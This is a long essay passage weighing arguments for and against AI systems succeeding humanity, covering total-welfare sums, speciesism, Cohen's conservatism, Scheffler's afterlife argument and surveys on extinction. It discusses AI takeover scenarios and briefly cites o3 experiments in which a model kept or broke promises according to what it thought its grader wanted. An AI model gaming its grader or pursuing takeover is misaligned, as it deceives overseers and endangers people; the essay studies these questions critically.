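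Barnett therefore weighs the risk to people now alive against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept delaying AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point. Current population and death figures support both judgements if AI would prevent most deaths. A ten-point cut in risk would prevent 830 million expected deaths, while about 64 million people die in a year. A one-point cut would prevent 83 million, while about 640 million people die in a decade.

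Barnett has also compared AI replacement with generational turnover. In both cases, he argues, one group of intelligent beings dies and another carries civilisation forward. He concludes that the usual case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species as a category, beyond concern for the people in it. To test how much people care about the species, he imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone gets a hundred years of utopia and a painless death, and then conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and then new humans take over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first.

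They probably would, but this shows only that they don't value the species above everything else. A fairer test would compare a hundred good years followed by aliens with a hundred good years followed by our own grandchildren. Many people would then choose the grandchildren, and they might have good reasons besides loyalty to their species.

Barnett also describes Bostrom's argument too narrowly. Bostrom was concerned with any event that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". AIs that took over the galaxies and did nothing worthwhile with them would curtail that potential. But Bostrom's larger figure counts simulated minds, so he did not require our successors to be biological. Whether *Astronomical Waste* applies to an AI takeover therefore depends on how good the AIs' civilisation would be, which is the subject of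 premise 6.

In the comments on Barnett's post, David Denkenberger objected that a human future and an AI future are very unlikely to be equally valuable, and that with so many lives involved, even a tiny difference would outweigh eight billion deaths. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now would probably only delay the loss of human control, and that the delay would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but did not think it certain. If the chance of keeping control were only one in a billion, and the AI future were worthless, preventing a takeover would still be worth 10²³ ÷ 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ lives, about 12,000 times the number of people now alive.

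But the same calculation would favour a takeover if the AI future were the better one, so we can't use it to decide which future to prefer. Barnett's better reply is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. This also weakens his own case, since he presumes that AIs would build a thriving civilisation. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AIs could look after themselves. Power stations would then fail and the AIs would stop running, so nothing would replace us.

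### A sum with one unknown

A simple sum shows how much the total view demands of the successors. Suppose the world can hold either 10 billion humans with 50 units of well-being each, or 100 billion AIs with 60 units each if they are conscious and none if they are not. Let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. Leaving out the cost of the transition, the AI world has the higher expected total if

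100 billion × 60 × *p* > 10 billion × 50

which is true whenever *p* is greater than one in twelve, or about 8.3 per cent. Someone who thought it 90 per cent likely that AIs feel nothing would still have to prefer them.

The result changes if human well-being counts for more, or if conscious AIs might suffer. In the table, "miserable" means that each AI has −60 units, and the totals are in billions.

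| Assumption | Working | Replacement wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The original sum | 500 ÷ 6,000 | 8.3% |
| Human well-being counts three times | 1,500 ÷ 6,000 | 25% |
| Human well-being counts twelve times | 6,000 ÷ 6,000 | Never |
| Conscious AIs have a 20% chance of being miserable | 500 ÷ (4,800 − 1,200) | 13.9% |
| Conscious AIs have a 40% chance of being miserable | 500 ÷ (3,600 − 2,400) | 41.7% |
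| Conscious AIs have a 50% chance of being miserable | The AIs' expected total is zero | Never |
| Human well-being counts three times, and conscious AIs have a 20% chance of being miserable | 1,500 ÷ 3,600 | 41.7% |

The most natural reason to give human well-being several times the weight of AI well-being is that the humans already exist and the AIs don't. This reason counts strongly against a violent takeover, because the people it would kill are alive now. It counts much less against Shiller's proposal. If everyone now alive lives out their life in comfort, the humans who miss out are people who will never be conceived, and they have no better claim to extra weight than AIs that haven't been built yet. On a strict person-affecting view, neither group's missed happiness counts at all.

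The original sum also leaves out the risk involved. If *p* is 10 per cent, the AI world has an expected total of 600 billion units, compared with 500 billion for the human world, but there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody on Earth would feel anything. Finding out first whether AIs are conscious, and replacing humans only if they are, would raise the expected total to 1,050 billion (0.1 × 6,000 billion + 0.9 × 500 billion). So even people who care only about the total have a strong reason to wait, provided that delay would reduce the total only slightly and research can settle the question.

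### Whether happier successors would excuse genocide

If a larger total of well-being can make up for the loss of humanity, it could seemingly also make up for a massacre. One of Barnett's critics compared this reasoning to a Nazi's, because it makes genocide acceptable whenever the replacements are happier, or less happy but much more numerous. Barnett answered that he would regard the death of every human as a devastating tragedy, and denies only that it would be astronomically worse than that. This shows that he isn't indifferent, but the critic objected to the moral theory, and someone who holds the total view can feel terrible about a massacre and still have to recommend it.

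The conquest of the Americas is a rough test of whether good successor lives make up for the loss. The Americas had perhaps 60 million people in 1492 and have about a billion today, who live much longer on average. Hardly anyone thinks that this excuses the conquest, or that it would if people there today were even happier. The population might have grown as much without any killing, but most people would judge the conquest the same way if they learned that the growth had depended on the killing.

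Defenders of the total view usually reply that genocide would in practice cause so much fear and grief, and set such a dangerous example, that it would never produce the best result. This is reasonable for human history, where the killers have mostly been wrong about how much better the world would be without their victims, but it is weaker for AI, because a painless takeover that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to grieve or learn from the example.

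The best reply to the objection is to give up the idea that only total wellbeing matters. Someone can accept McMahan's limits on killing and still think that an AI civilisation would be good. Shiller's argument still holds on this view because it involves no killing, but a violent takeover would be unacceptable however happy the AIs were afterwards.

### AIs without feelings and goals without value

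Many people's first objection to premise 6 is that AIs may not experience anything. Bostrom has compared a world of brilliant but unfeeling machines to "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the objection is confused, because it assumes that biological matter has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. Some people do assume this, but *Should The Future Be Human?* raises a different possibility, that only a few kinds of information processing are conscious, whatever they run on. A computer that copied a human brain in detail might then be conscious, while today's AIs, which work quite differently, might not be.

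Barnett has also argued that AIs might be more conscious than we are. This is possible too, and the table shows how much depends on it. But nobody can reliably measure an AI's consciousness, and an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

Consciousness alone would not be enough to make up for the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, say they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day build some that surpass it. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect it to kill everyone and then do nothing worthwhile. They think even a conscious superintelligence would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing, conscious beings, and would use up the resources such beings need.

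Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer who values complexity is reassured that an AI will have complicated goals. The AI kills everyone on Earth and the young of several alien species, and it fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but the puppets feel nothing and nobody is watching.

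Barnett suggests in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people expect too little of AIs because they picture one that only wants to make paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that even unaligned AIs, which do not share human preferences, will probably learn from human data and so will largely share our social and moral concepts.

That makes the puppet shows less likely, but it is possible to understand a moral concept without caring about it, as a con man understands trust. In the o3 experiments, a model kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted, which is a reason not to infer good aims from a good grasp of ethics. It isn't safe to assume bad aims either, and Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that the future would be worthless than the evidence from present models can justify.

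The sum assumes that there will be 100 billion AIs living well, which also depends on the AIs' goals. Even if AIs were certain to be conscious, it would take more than 8.3 billion of them at 60 units each to exceed the total welfare of 10 billion humans at 50. A single superintelligence that covered the planet in unconscious machinery would fall far short of that total, unless its own welfare were almost unimaginably high.

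### Whether we might owe it to AIs to create them

Some philosophers do think that AIs could enjoy themselves on that scale. Carl Shulman and Bostrom use the word "superbeneficiaries" for beings that could get much more well-being than humans do from the same resources. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) describes how AIs might feel more intense pleasure than we can, fit more experience into each hour, or copy themselves until they far outnumbered us. Utilitarians might then have a duty to create them and to put their interests ahead of ours.

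Conklin argues that a duty to create AIs would give way to a stronger duty not to create them. She starts from the view that people should have fewer children for a while because climate change threatens humanity's survival. AIs would also use a lot of energy, and they need rare metals that we are bad at recycling. If we had to keep creating more of them, we would run out of materials and make climate change worse. That would endanger both us and the AIs, since floods and fires destroy computers and a power grid is much harder to move than a person.

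Conklin's argument usefully challenges the idea that more happy beings are always better, but it depends on present technology. Shiller thinks that artificial creatures would need fewer resources than we do, because they would not need farmland. If he is right, the environmental case would favour AIs. Conklin's reasoning also supports a pause more than a permanent ban, since people who want smaller families for the sake of the climate expect births to recover once the population is sustainable. A small number of AIs running on clean power would immediately avoid most of her objections.

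### What Christiano and Alexander would ask of a successor

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Scott Alexander have both tried to say which AIs would make acceptable successors. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what its makers want.

Christiano mostly cares about what the AI would do with the universe. An AI that can suffer might deserve kindness and still be a terrible choice of ruler. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, especially as companies learn to make AIs that seem lovable. People who think of AIs as our children imagine them spreading through the galaxy and making strange art. He thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy and maximising its equivalent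 of profit.

Alexander is more concerned with what the AIs themselves would be like. He does not expect them to be conscious, distinct individuals who care about art and philosophy unless people work to make them so. Millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Any AI with a goal would study physics, because physics is useful, but humans may make music only because of accidents in how our brains evolved. AIs ruthlessly optimised for some task might not care about music.

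The two tests can give different results. Suppose an unconscious AI devoted itself to creating happy, curious beings and then left them alone. Christiano could welcome it as a successor, while Alexander would presumably accept the beings it created but not the AI. A society of conscious, artistic AIs that kept other conscious beings as slaves could meet several of Alexander's conditions and still fail Christiano's test.

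Alexander adds that it matters how the AIs take over. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth, and thinks we should fight the aliens if we can, even if they are conscious and more advanced than we are. He says it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that beings who would violate our rights to life, liberty and property are not as superior as they think.

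Christiano reaches a similar condition with a thought experiment. He imagines creating an AI by simulating the evolution of a whole civilisation, then letting its members out into our world. We could decide whether to trust them by watching whether they would take the same chance on a civilisation they had simulated themselves. Beings that would never trust anyone else with power would fail this test. He admits that the plan is implausible and even "completely insane", but it applies the golden rule to strangers.

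Neither man recommends handing over the world to the first AI that seems nice. Christiano tentatively guessed that an unaligned AI would make up for about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned one, but he thought further study could change that figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent. He would prefer an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because the aligned one would let us keep thinking before we did anything irreversible.

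### Whether ordinary turnover replaces anyone

The comparison with generations would support premise 6 if we already accepted that new lives make up for old ones. But we don't usually treat births as making up for deaths. About twice as many people are born each year as die, yet nobody would offer this fact to a widow as consolation. Doctors who could save an 80-year-old would not let her die because two babies had just been born.

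The deaths also do not cause the births. *Against Animal Replaceability* argues that a new life can make up for a killing only if it is a consequence of the killing, and that what follows from a series of actions is not a consequence of each action on its own. A farmer who kills a hen still has to decide to hatch another, so the killing by itself produces no new hen. Even if this argument fails for hens, in human families the births usually come before the deaths. Most grandchildren are born while their grandparents are still alive, and would have been born even if their grandparents had lived another fifty years.

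We accept generational turnover because so far nobody has been able to prevent it, and because no one kills the old to make room for the young. The first reason would no longer hold if medicine could stop people ageing. A government that withheld the cure from everyone over 80 to make room for more babies would be letting some people die for the sake of others who did not yet exist. It might say that everyone should have a fair turn on a crowded planet, which is a better argument than that babies make up for the dead. But it would have to justify the policy to the people it was refusing to treat, which no generation has had to do so far.

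## Whether something of value ends with humankind

Premise 7 is that nothing else of value ends with humankind. It concerns whatever might be lost even if AIs took over without harming anybody and went on to live well. Ordinary turnover replaces every person within about 120 years, but the generations overlap, so there are always humans to teach the young to talk and to bury the dead. If humans died out and AIs carried on, that continuity would end.

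Billions of people are going to die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference extinction makes is that nobody survives them, and asks why that should matter. One common answer is that a great many happy people could live in the future. But happy AIs would do just as well by that reasoning, so anyone who rejects premise 7 needs a reason to want the survivors to be human.

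### Musk's birthday and the human prejudice

Larry Page seems to have thought there was no respectable reason to favor humans over AI. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes Business Insider's account of his quarrel with Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, which apparently ended their friendship. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human, and said with an expletive that he liked humanity.

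The philosopher Bernard Williams defended much the same answer in his essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and supports. Williams argued that people can put humans first without thinking, as critics of speciesism suppose they must, that humans are the most important beings in the universe. The universe has no point of view, he replied, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Humans are important to us, and that is enough to explain why we go to great lengths to rescue someone from a burning building when all we know is that a human being is inside.

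Williams's opponents usually want us to care about features such as consciousness or rationality, whoever has them, rather than about being human. Williams asked why those features should count. If they count because we value them, then being human can count too, since we also value that. If the world is simply better with rational beings in it, whatever anybody thinks, he believed we were again imagining that our own best features are "being cheered on by the universe". Faggella, who compared consciousness to a flame that humanity happens to be carrying, ought to answer the same question, because as far as we know only people have ever wanted consciousness to be carried further.

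The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that pain is bad whether or not anyone disapproves of it, and that we can see this without believing in a cosmic order. Most people will agree with him about pain. Grau answers that if there are such reasons that don't depend on what we want, one of them may be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Williams's view could therefore still be right, though Grau's answer doesn't show that it is.

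Williams tested his view by imagining aliens who are cleverer and morally better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be better if they painlessly cured us of our prejudices and some of our cultural habits, or removed us altogether. He suspected that people who judge only by impartial standards might have to help the aliens, since such people could not be sure that their own reluctance wasn't just another selfish prejudice. Everyone else would face the simpler question "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

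Singer answered that he was on the side that does what is right. If a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should accept our own removal, though he considered it far-fetched that any judge would find this. Savulescu allows people to fight the aliens out of self-interest, even if the aliens are morally in the right. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether resistance could be morally right. He also objects that Savulescu passes over the aliens who only want to improve us. Those aliens most resemble the AIs in a friendly handover, which would leave all humans alive but no longer in control of anything.

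Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, doubts that moral aliens would harm us. It argues that humans have thought of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, so wiser beings would surely have thought of it too. Perhaps wise AIs would as well. But humans invented the rule for science fiction. They have rarely followed it with less powerful peoples, and even less often with animals such as mice.

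### Loyalty to a species, a nation and a race

Williams compared humans who resist the aliens with a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to dominate or absorb it. He seems to have respected such loyalty, but he knew that lies and violence often come with it. The comparison therefore risks weakening his case. In the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a philosophy teacher asks which group loyalties are acceptable, and why favouring one's own group would not always need a justification.

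Williams observed that racists, when asked why race matters, tend to make false claims about intelligence or character, while people who say "it's a human being" usually offer no further reason and don't seem to need one. Savulescu rightly points out that a racist could also refuse to give further reasons. The difference is in how racists have usually behaved, so it can't justify condemning loyalty to one's race while excusing loyalty to humans. Williams himself admitted that it does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

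Williams also observed that oppressed people come to speak for themselves and demand their freedom, whereas animals never will. That difference is real, but it gives little support for disregarding AIs, since a chatbot can already write such a demand. It is uncertain whether an AI that asked for its freedom would mean it, but if it did, Williams's distinction would put it with the oppressed people.

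Savulescu thinks species membership is an arbitrary fact about chromosomes or interbreeding. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind very much, and he concludes from this that species does not matter to us. Grau concludes instead that "human being" is not a genetic term in ordinary speech, and that we would simply say some human beings had turned out to be made of silicon. This defends Williams against Savulescu's objection, but it has an implication that opponents of AI succession may not like. If someone is one of us because of a shared life rather than shared chemistry, then an AI that had lived among people as those silicon neighbours had might become one of us too, though present chatbots have not lived anything like such a life.

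A harder case is a man who wants the people of the next century to be white but insists that he wishes nobody harm. Most of us would find this ugly, although his wish has the same form as Musk's. One reason is that people with such wishes have so often planned to harm whoever was in the way. Another is that skin colour in itself makes almost no difference to what a life is like, so it is hard to see what he is being loyal to. It is easier to defend Welsh speakers who want their grandchildren to speak Welsh. English would serve the grandchildren just as well for most purposes, and the grandparents need not think less of the English. They know and love a way of life and would like it to go on. Few people call this prejudice, though many would if Welsh speakers turned English children away from hospitals.

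Loyalty to humankind seems more like the Welsh case, because there is a distinctive way of life to be loyal to. A human life includes a childhood, a body that gets hungry and old, and usually some people one would die for, and AIs may have none of these. But this defence of loyalty depends on those features, and a defender of succession can fairly ask what would happen if AIs came to share them, or if altered humans lost them. Someone loyal to the species would then favour different successors from someone loyal to the way of life.

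The Welsh case also suggests that such a loyalty permits us to want humans to continue and to decline to build our own replacements. Page was complaining on behalf of digital beings who did not exist, and choosing not to create them does not give any existing being's interests too little weight. The charge of speciesism would be much stronger against someone who ignored the suffering of an AI that was already running. Barnett's version of the charge, that people who want to delay AI prefer their own species, may well be true of many of them, but Williams would have questioned whether that preference is wrong.

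### Relatives, forests and territory

Panickssery, who told the story of the chimpanzees and the llamas, bases her opposition to successionism on this kind of loyalty. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She grants that a definition of value on which only biological humans count would be hard to justify, but she thinks she doesn't need one, just as she doesn't need a theory to prefer her own family. She expects other people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, not to prefer hers.

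Her example proves less than it seems to, because killing or sterilising her relatives would be wrong even if nobody replaced them. A closer parallel to a gentle succession is a couple who want a baby when they could bring up an artificial child that would probably be happier. Many people would want the baby and feel no need to justify it. However, a couple's love for a baby they are expecting is much stronger than anyone's love for people in the distant future. One reader of a similar argument felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. When asked whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, this reader replied that they did not plan to have children.

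A parent's loyalty can extend to descendants they will never meet. A mother who loves her daughter has a reason to want the daughter's children to do well, because the daughter will care about them, and those children will care about their own. The concern weakens with each generation, but it doesn't have to stop while there are more generations to come. It would stop at the last human, unless she cared about an AI in the same way.

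Panickssery says biology gave her this preference. Another reader objected that biology also gave him a strong wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. So a preference doesn't deserve respect merely because it is innate. But most people who think about their love for their families are glad to have it, while few are glad to be vindictive.

Another opponent of successionism imagines someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic trees. You say that you like the greenness and the birdsong, and he promises more of both. He offers more of anything else you name, and you may still be sure that you want the forest. The same writer notes that attempts to define ultimate value lead to absurd results. If complexity is what matters, the best possible world may be random noise, and if entropy is what matters, it is a thin cloud of gas. The writer concludes that people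 should not give up their place in the world because somebody claims to have proved that another arrangement would be better. On this view, they are entitled to go on living, having children and holding power simply because they want to.

One critic replied that plastic makes the case too easy. He would be delighted by a better forest, perhaps one with taller living trees, more kinds of animals and no ticks, but he would not want it to replace every other forest on Earth. He also asked why only people who oppose AI should have the right to pursue their own goals. The founders of AI companies have goals too, and AIs might also have goals and could decide that they were entitled to everything within reach.

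The best answer is that a right to hold your own ground, like a right to your own house, has to include respect for other people's. That would rule out conquest by AIs and limit the founders, who are risking much that does not belong to them. But it does little against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody takes anything by force.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the chief reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species sooner, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, an impartial judge might one day accept premise 7 even though the last humans would have excellent reasons to reject it.

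### Existing things and better ones

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher best known as a Marxist, defends a conservative bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something of greater value. He says we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it, and this reason for keeping it does not depend on its being ours. We can also value a thing because of its special relation to us. He adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

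If a vandal burned a Vermeer and left a slightly better painting in its place, the museum would have lost something, even though its collection was now more valuable. In Singer's image of beings as jars, only the contents matter, but Cohen thought that the beings themselves matter too.

*Philosophy, et cetera* (2008), a philosophy blog, objects that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. None of us would swap the people we love for strangers we would get on with even better. According to the blog, love distorts our preferences here, which is fortunate but not strictly rational, and there is no reason to extend this bias to things we have no personal connection with. By contrast, Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. His opening example is from 1985, when the Coca-Cola Company replaced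 its classic formula with New Coke. The new drink had done better in blind tastings, but customers complained so much that the company brought the old one back within three months. It is not obvious that these customers were making a mistake, even if they may have been sentimental.

A more serious difficulty is that Cohen's bias protects only things that already exist. The 8.3 billion people now alive will die in any case, and most of their descendants do not exist yet. If everyone lives a full life and nobody has children, no existing person has been exchanged for anything. So Cohen's argument counts against a gentle succession only if humankind is itself a valuable thing that is more than its present members, as an orchestra is more than its current players.

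Cohen also accepted that the bias has limits, and he called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it means giving up value that we could have had. In the case of AIs, that could be an enormous amount of value. If they would enjoy twelve times as much well-being as humans, someone who shares Cohen's attitude has to decide whether the bias extends that far, and the principle alone is not enough to decide it.

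Cohen's conservatism would not stop people from changing, either. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that it gives no sweeping objection to improving human beings by technology, and may even support improvements that preserve what is valuable about us. They concede that it might reasonably limit how we make those improvements. By this reasoning, humans who altered themselves step by step could still preserve humankind, while AIs built from scratch would replace it. Torres distinguishes transformed people from new digital beings but thinks both would lead to our disappearance. If the reasoning above is right, that distinction matters much more than Torres allows.

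### What would survive if humanity survived

Cohen's argument depends on humanity itself being valuable, an idea that Johann Frick defends. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two reasons for wanting our species to last. One is that we should make the number of happy lives as large as possible, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth caring about for its own sake, and that keeping humanity going is the appropriate response to that value.

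Frick's second reason is useful to people who think that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, and many parents seem to share it, since they don't think it was wrong to stop at two children. The intuition makes it hard to explain why it would be bad for humanity to die out peacefully, because all that would be missing is extra people. Frick's second reason explains this without requiring us to create as many people as possible, since half a billion humans would keep humanity in existence as surely as 10 billion would. By the same reasoning, a hundred billion happy AIs would not make up for humanity's end, just as a thriving population of wolves does not make up for the extinction of tigers.

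Frick asks what humanity's survival would consist in, but leaves the question open. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that discusses Frick, suggests that most people seem to use the word to mean something more like a corporate body that exists apart from its members, not simply all living humans.

Frick's claim that humanity has final value is hard to use against AI succession on either obvious reading of "humanity". If humanity is the biological species, then a few million people living in comfort on a reserve, with AIs running everything else, would fully preserve its value. That is roughly Musk's scenario in which AIs keep humans like pet Labradors, and even Shiller could allow it. If humanity is instead a long-running enterprise of science, art, argument and self-government, the people on the reserve might have let it end, but AIs could conceivably take it over, as new members take over a club. A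 critic of succession would have to say that humanity is both, an enterprise that only humans can carry on. Most people probably mean something close to this, but it needs an argument beyond the claim that humanity has final value.

### Whether AI heirs could give us a future to work for

Samuel Scheffler approaches the question through what people care about now. Besides the infertile world of *The Children of Men*, he asks you to imagine that you will live out your full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You would lose no years, yet he expects that much of what you now do would lose its point here too. Most of us cope fairly well with knowing that everyone now alive will die, but find it much harder to cope with the thought that no one will come after them. In a passage that Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes, he infers that, in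 a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

He claims that the last generation would be miserable, and that their misery would be evidence of how much we already rely on the existence of people we will never meet. The University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) summarises a 2015 lecture in which he traced this concern to a conservative disposition to preserve and sustain what we value, and compared it with Cohen's.

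The philosopher Agnes Callard shares Scheffler's reaction and is troubled by it. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she tells Hanson that this reaction makes humanity look like a pyramid scheme. There is bound to be a last generation some day. If its members' lives have no meaning because nobody follows them, then the generation before them has been working for people whose lives have no meaning, and so on back to us.

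Hanson replied with a result from game theory. Players who know which round of a game will be the last have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before. If they don't know when the game will end, cooperation can survive, and each generation can likewise reasonably expect another. Callard thought this only hid the problem, since not knowing when a pyramid scheme will collapse doesn't make it any sounder. Hanson's better reply was to deny that our lives get *all* their meaning from later people. He compared the last generation to colonists on Mars who see an asteroid hit the Earth. They would be very sad to have lost 99 per cent of humanity, but they would not lie on the couch and stare at the wall.

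Hanson also described two civilisations, one with a billion people in each of ten generations and the other with a million in each of 10,000. Both contain 10 billion lives, so they are equally good on the total view if the lives are equally good. He recalled that people clearly preferred the longer-lasting one, though he wasn't sure he had ever asked about this in a proper survey. Callard suspected that they were imagining themselves living in it and wanted to be far from the end. Either way, adding up well-being does not explain the preference for humanity lasting longer.

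Whether AIs could provide the future that Scheffler thinks we need depends on what a person's work requires from those who come later. A mathematician needs somebody to understand her proof and build on it, and AIs could do that very well. A cancer researcher needs there to be people with bodies who can benefit from a cure. Someone who teaches children to sing in a church choir needs successors who care about the music or about God. An AI that sang every note correctly, but only because people had trained it to, would meet that need no better than a recording. A man who plants an orchard for his grandchildren needs those grandchildren in particular. AI heirs would therefore suit some lives much better than others, and they would suit the lives of researchers unusually well. This may help to explain why the idea of succession appeals more to people at AI conferences than to most other people.

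Lavazza and Vilaça, defending their 2024 paper *Human extinction and AI*, are more hopeful. They suppose that the Earth has become uninhabitable for creatures like us, and propose leaving behind silicon successors with human-like thinking and the dispositions we consider our best. Even if these successors felt nothing, they could serve as witnesses to what humans had done, and might find a way to produce conscious beings again. This would be some consolation to people who were dying out anyway, but it is no reason to choose extinction. Panickssery agrees that a worthy successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly inevitable. The value of an unconscious witness is also doubtful, because unless conscious beings returned, no one would be aware of what it had recorded.

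Human heirs can also fail to provide continuity. Hanson imagines a family that has kept a grocery for ten generations until the children decide to go into software. Most of us think the parents should accept this, but he expects everyone to have some limit past which they would disown their descendants. Many readers of his book *The Age of Em*, about a future of emulated human minds, said they would rather everything ended than have such heirs. If Scheffler's argument rests on our wish to preserve what we value, it favours whoever will go on valuing the same things, whether or not they are human. At present, humans are much the safer choice, because we know that people can love music or a god for thousands of years and do not yet know whether an AI can love anything.

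### How bad people judge extinction to be

Psychologists have tested some of these reactions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then used a question from Parfit to test whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad. Participants compared a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone can see that the last is worst. Parfit's question is whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. He thought the second difference was much greater, because only extinction deprives humanity of its future.

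The researchers asked versions of this question of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who judged the second step bigger, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
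| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims of extinction and neglect the long-term future unless reminded of it. But the people they surveyed who work to reduce extinction risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

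The low figures in the top row may support premise 7 less than they seem to, because the test for finding extinction uniquely bad is very demanding. If each death counts as a loss of 1, and the end of humanity as a further loss of *E*, then with today's population the first step is a loss of 0.8 × 8.3 billion, or about 6.6 billion. The second is a loss of 0.2 × 8.3 billion + *E*, or about 1.7 billion + *E*, so it is bigger only if *E* is more than about 5 billion. Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad in itself as 4 billion deaths would still appear in the table as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

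The version in which people become unable to have children is the closest to a gentle succession, because nobody dies early. Nearly half of the British participants thought the second step was bigger in that case. Among the American participants, the share who thought so rose from 19 to 29 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In one American sample, 69 per cent of 185 people said yes, as did 66 per cent of 251 people in a second American sample and 70 per cent of 143 people in China. Between 6 and 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. On average, participants thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though less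 bad than a painful one.

None of these questions includes AI successors, so the answers are hard to apply to premise 7. In the utopia version, Schubert and colleagues told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and our duty to protect future generations. AIs that had learned from our books might preserve much of that progress, but they could do nothing for human generations that never existed. A more useful question would describe a world in which people stop having children while AIs keep the libraries open and continue the research. The answers would help show how much of the public's concern is for what humans have made and how much is for the continued existence of humans.
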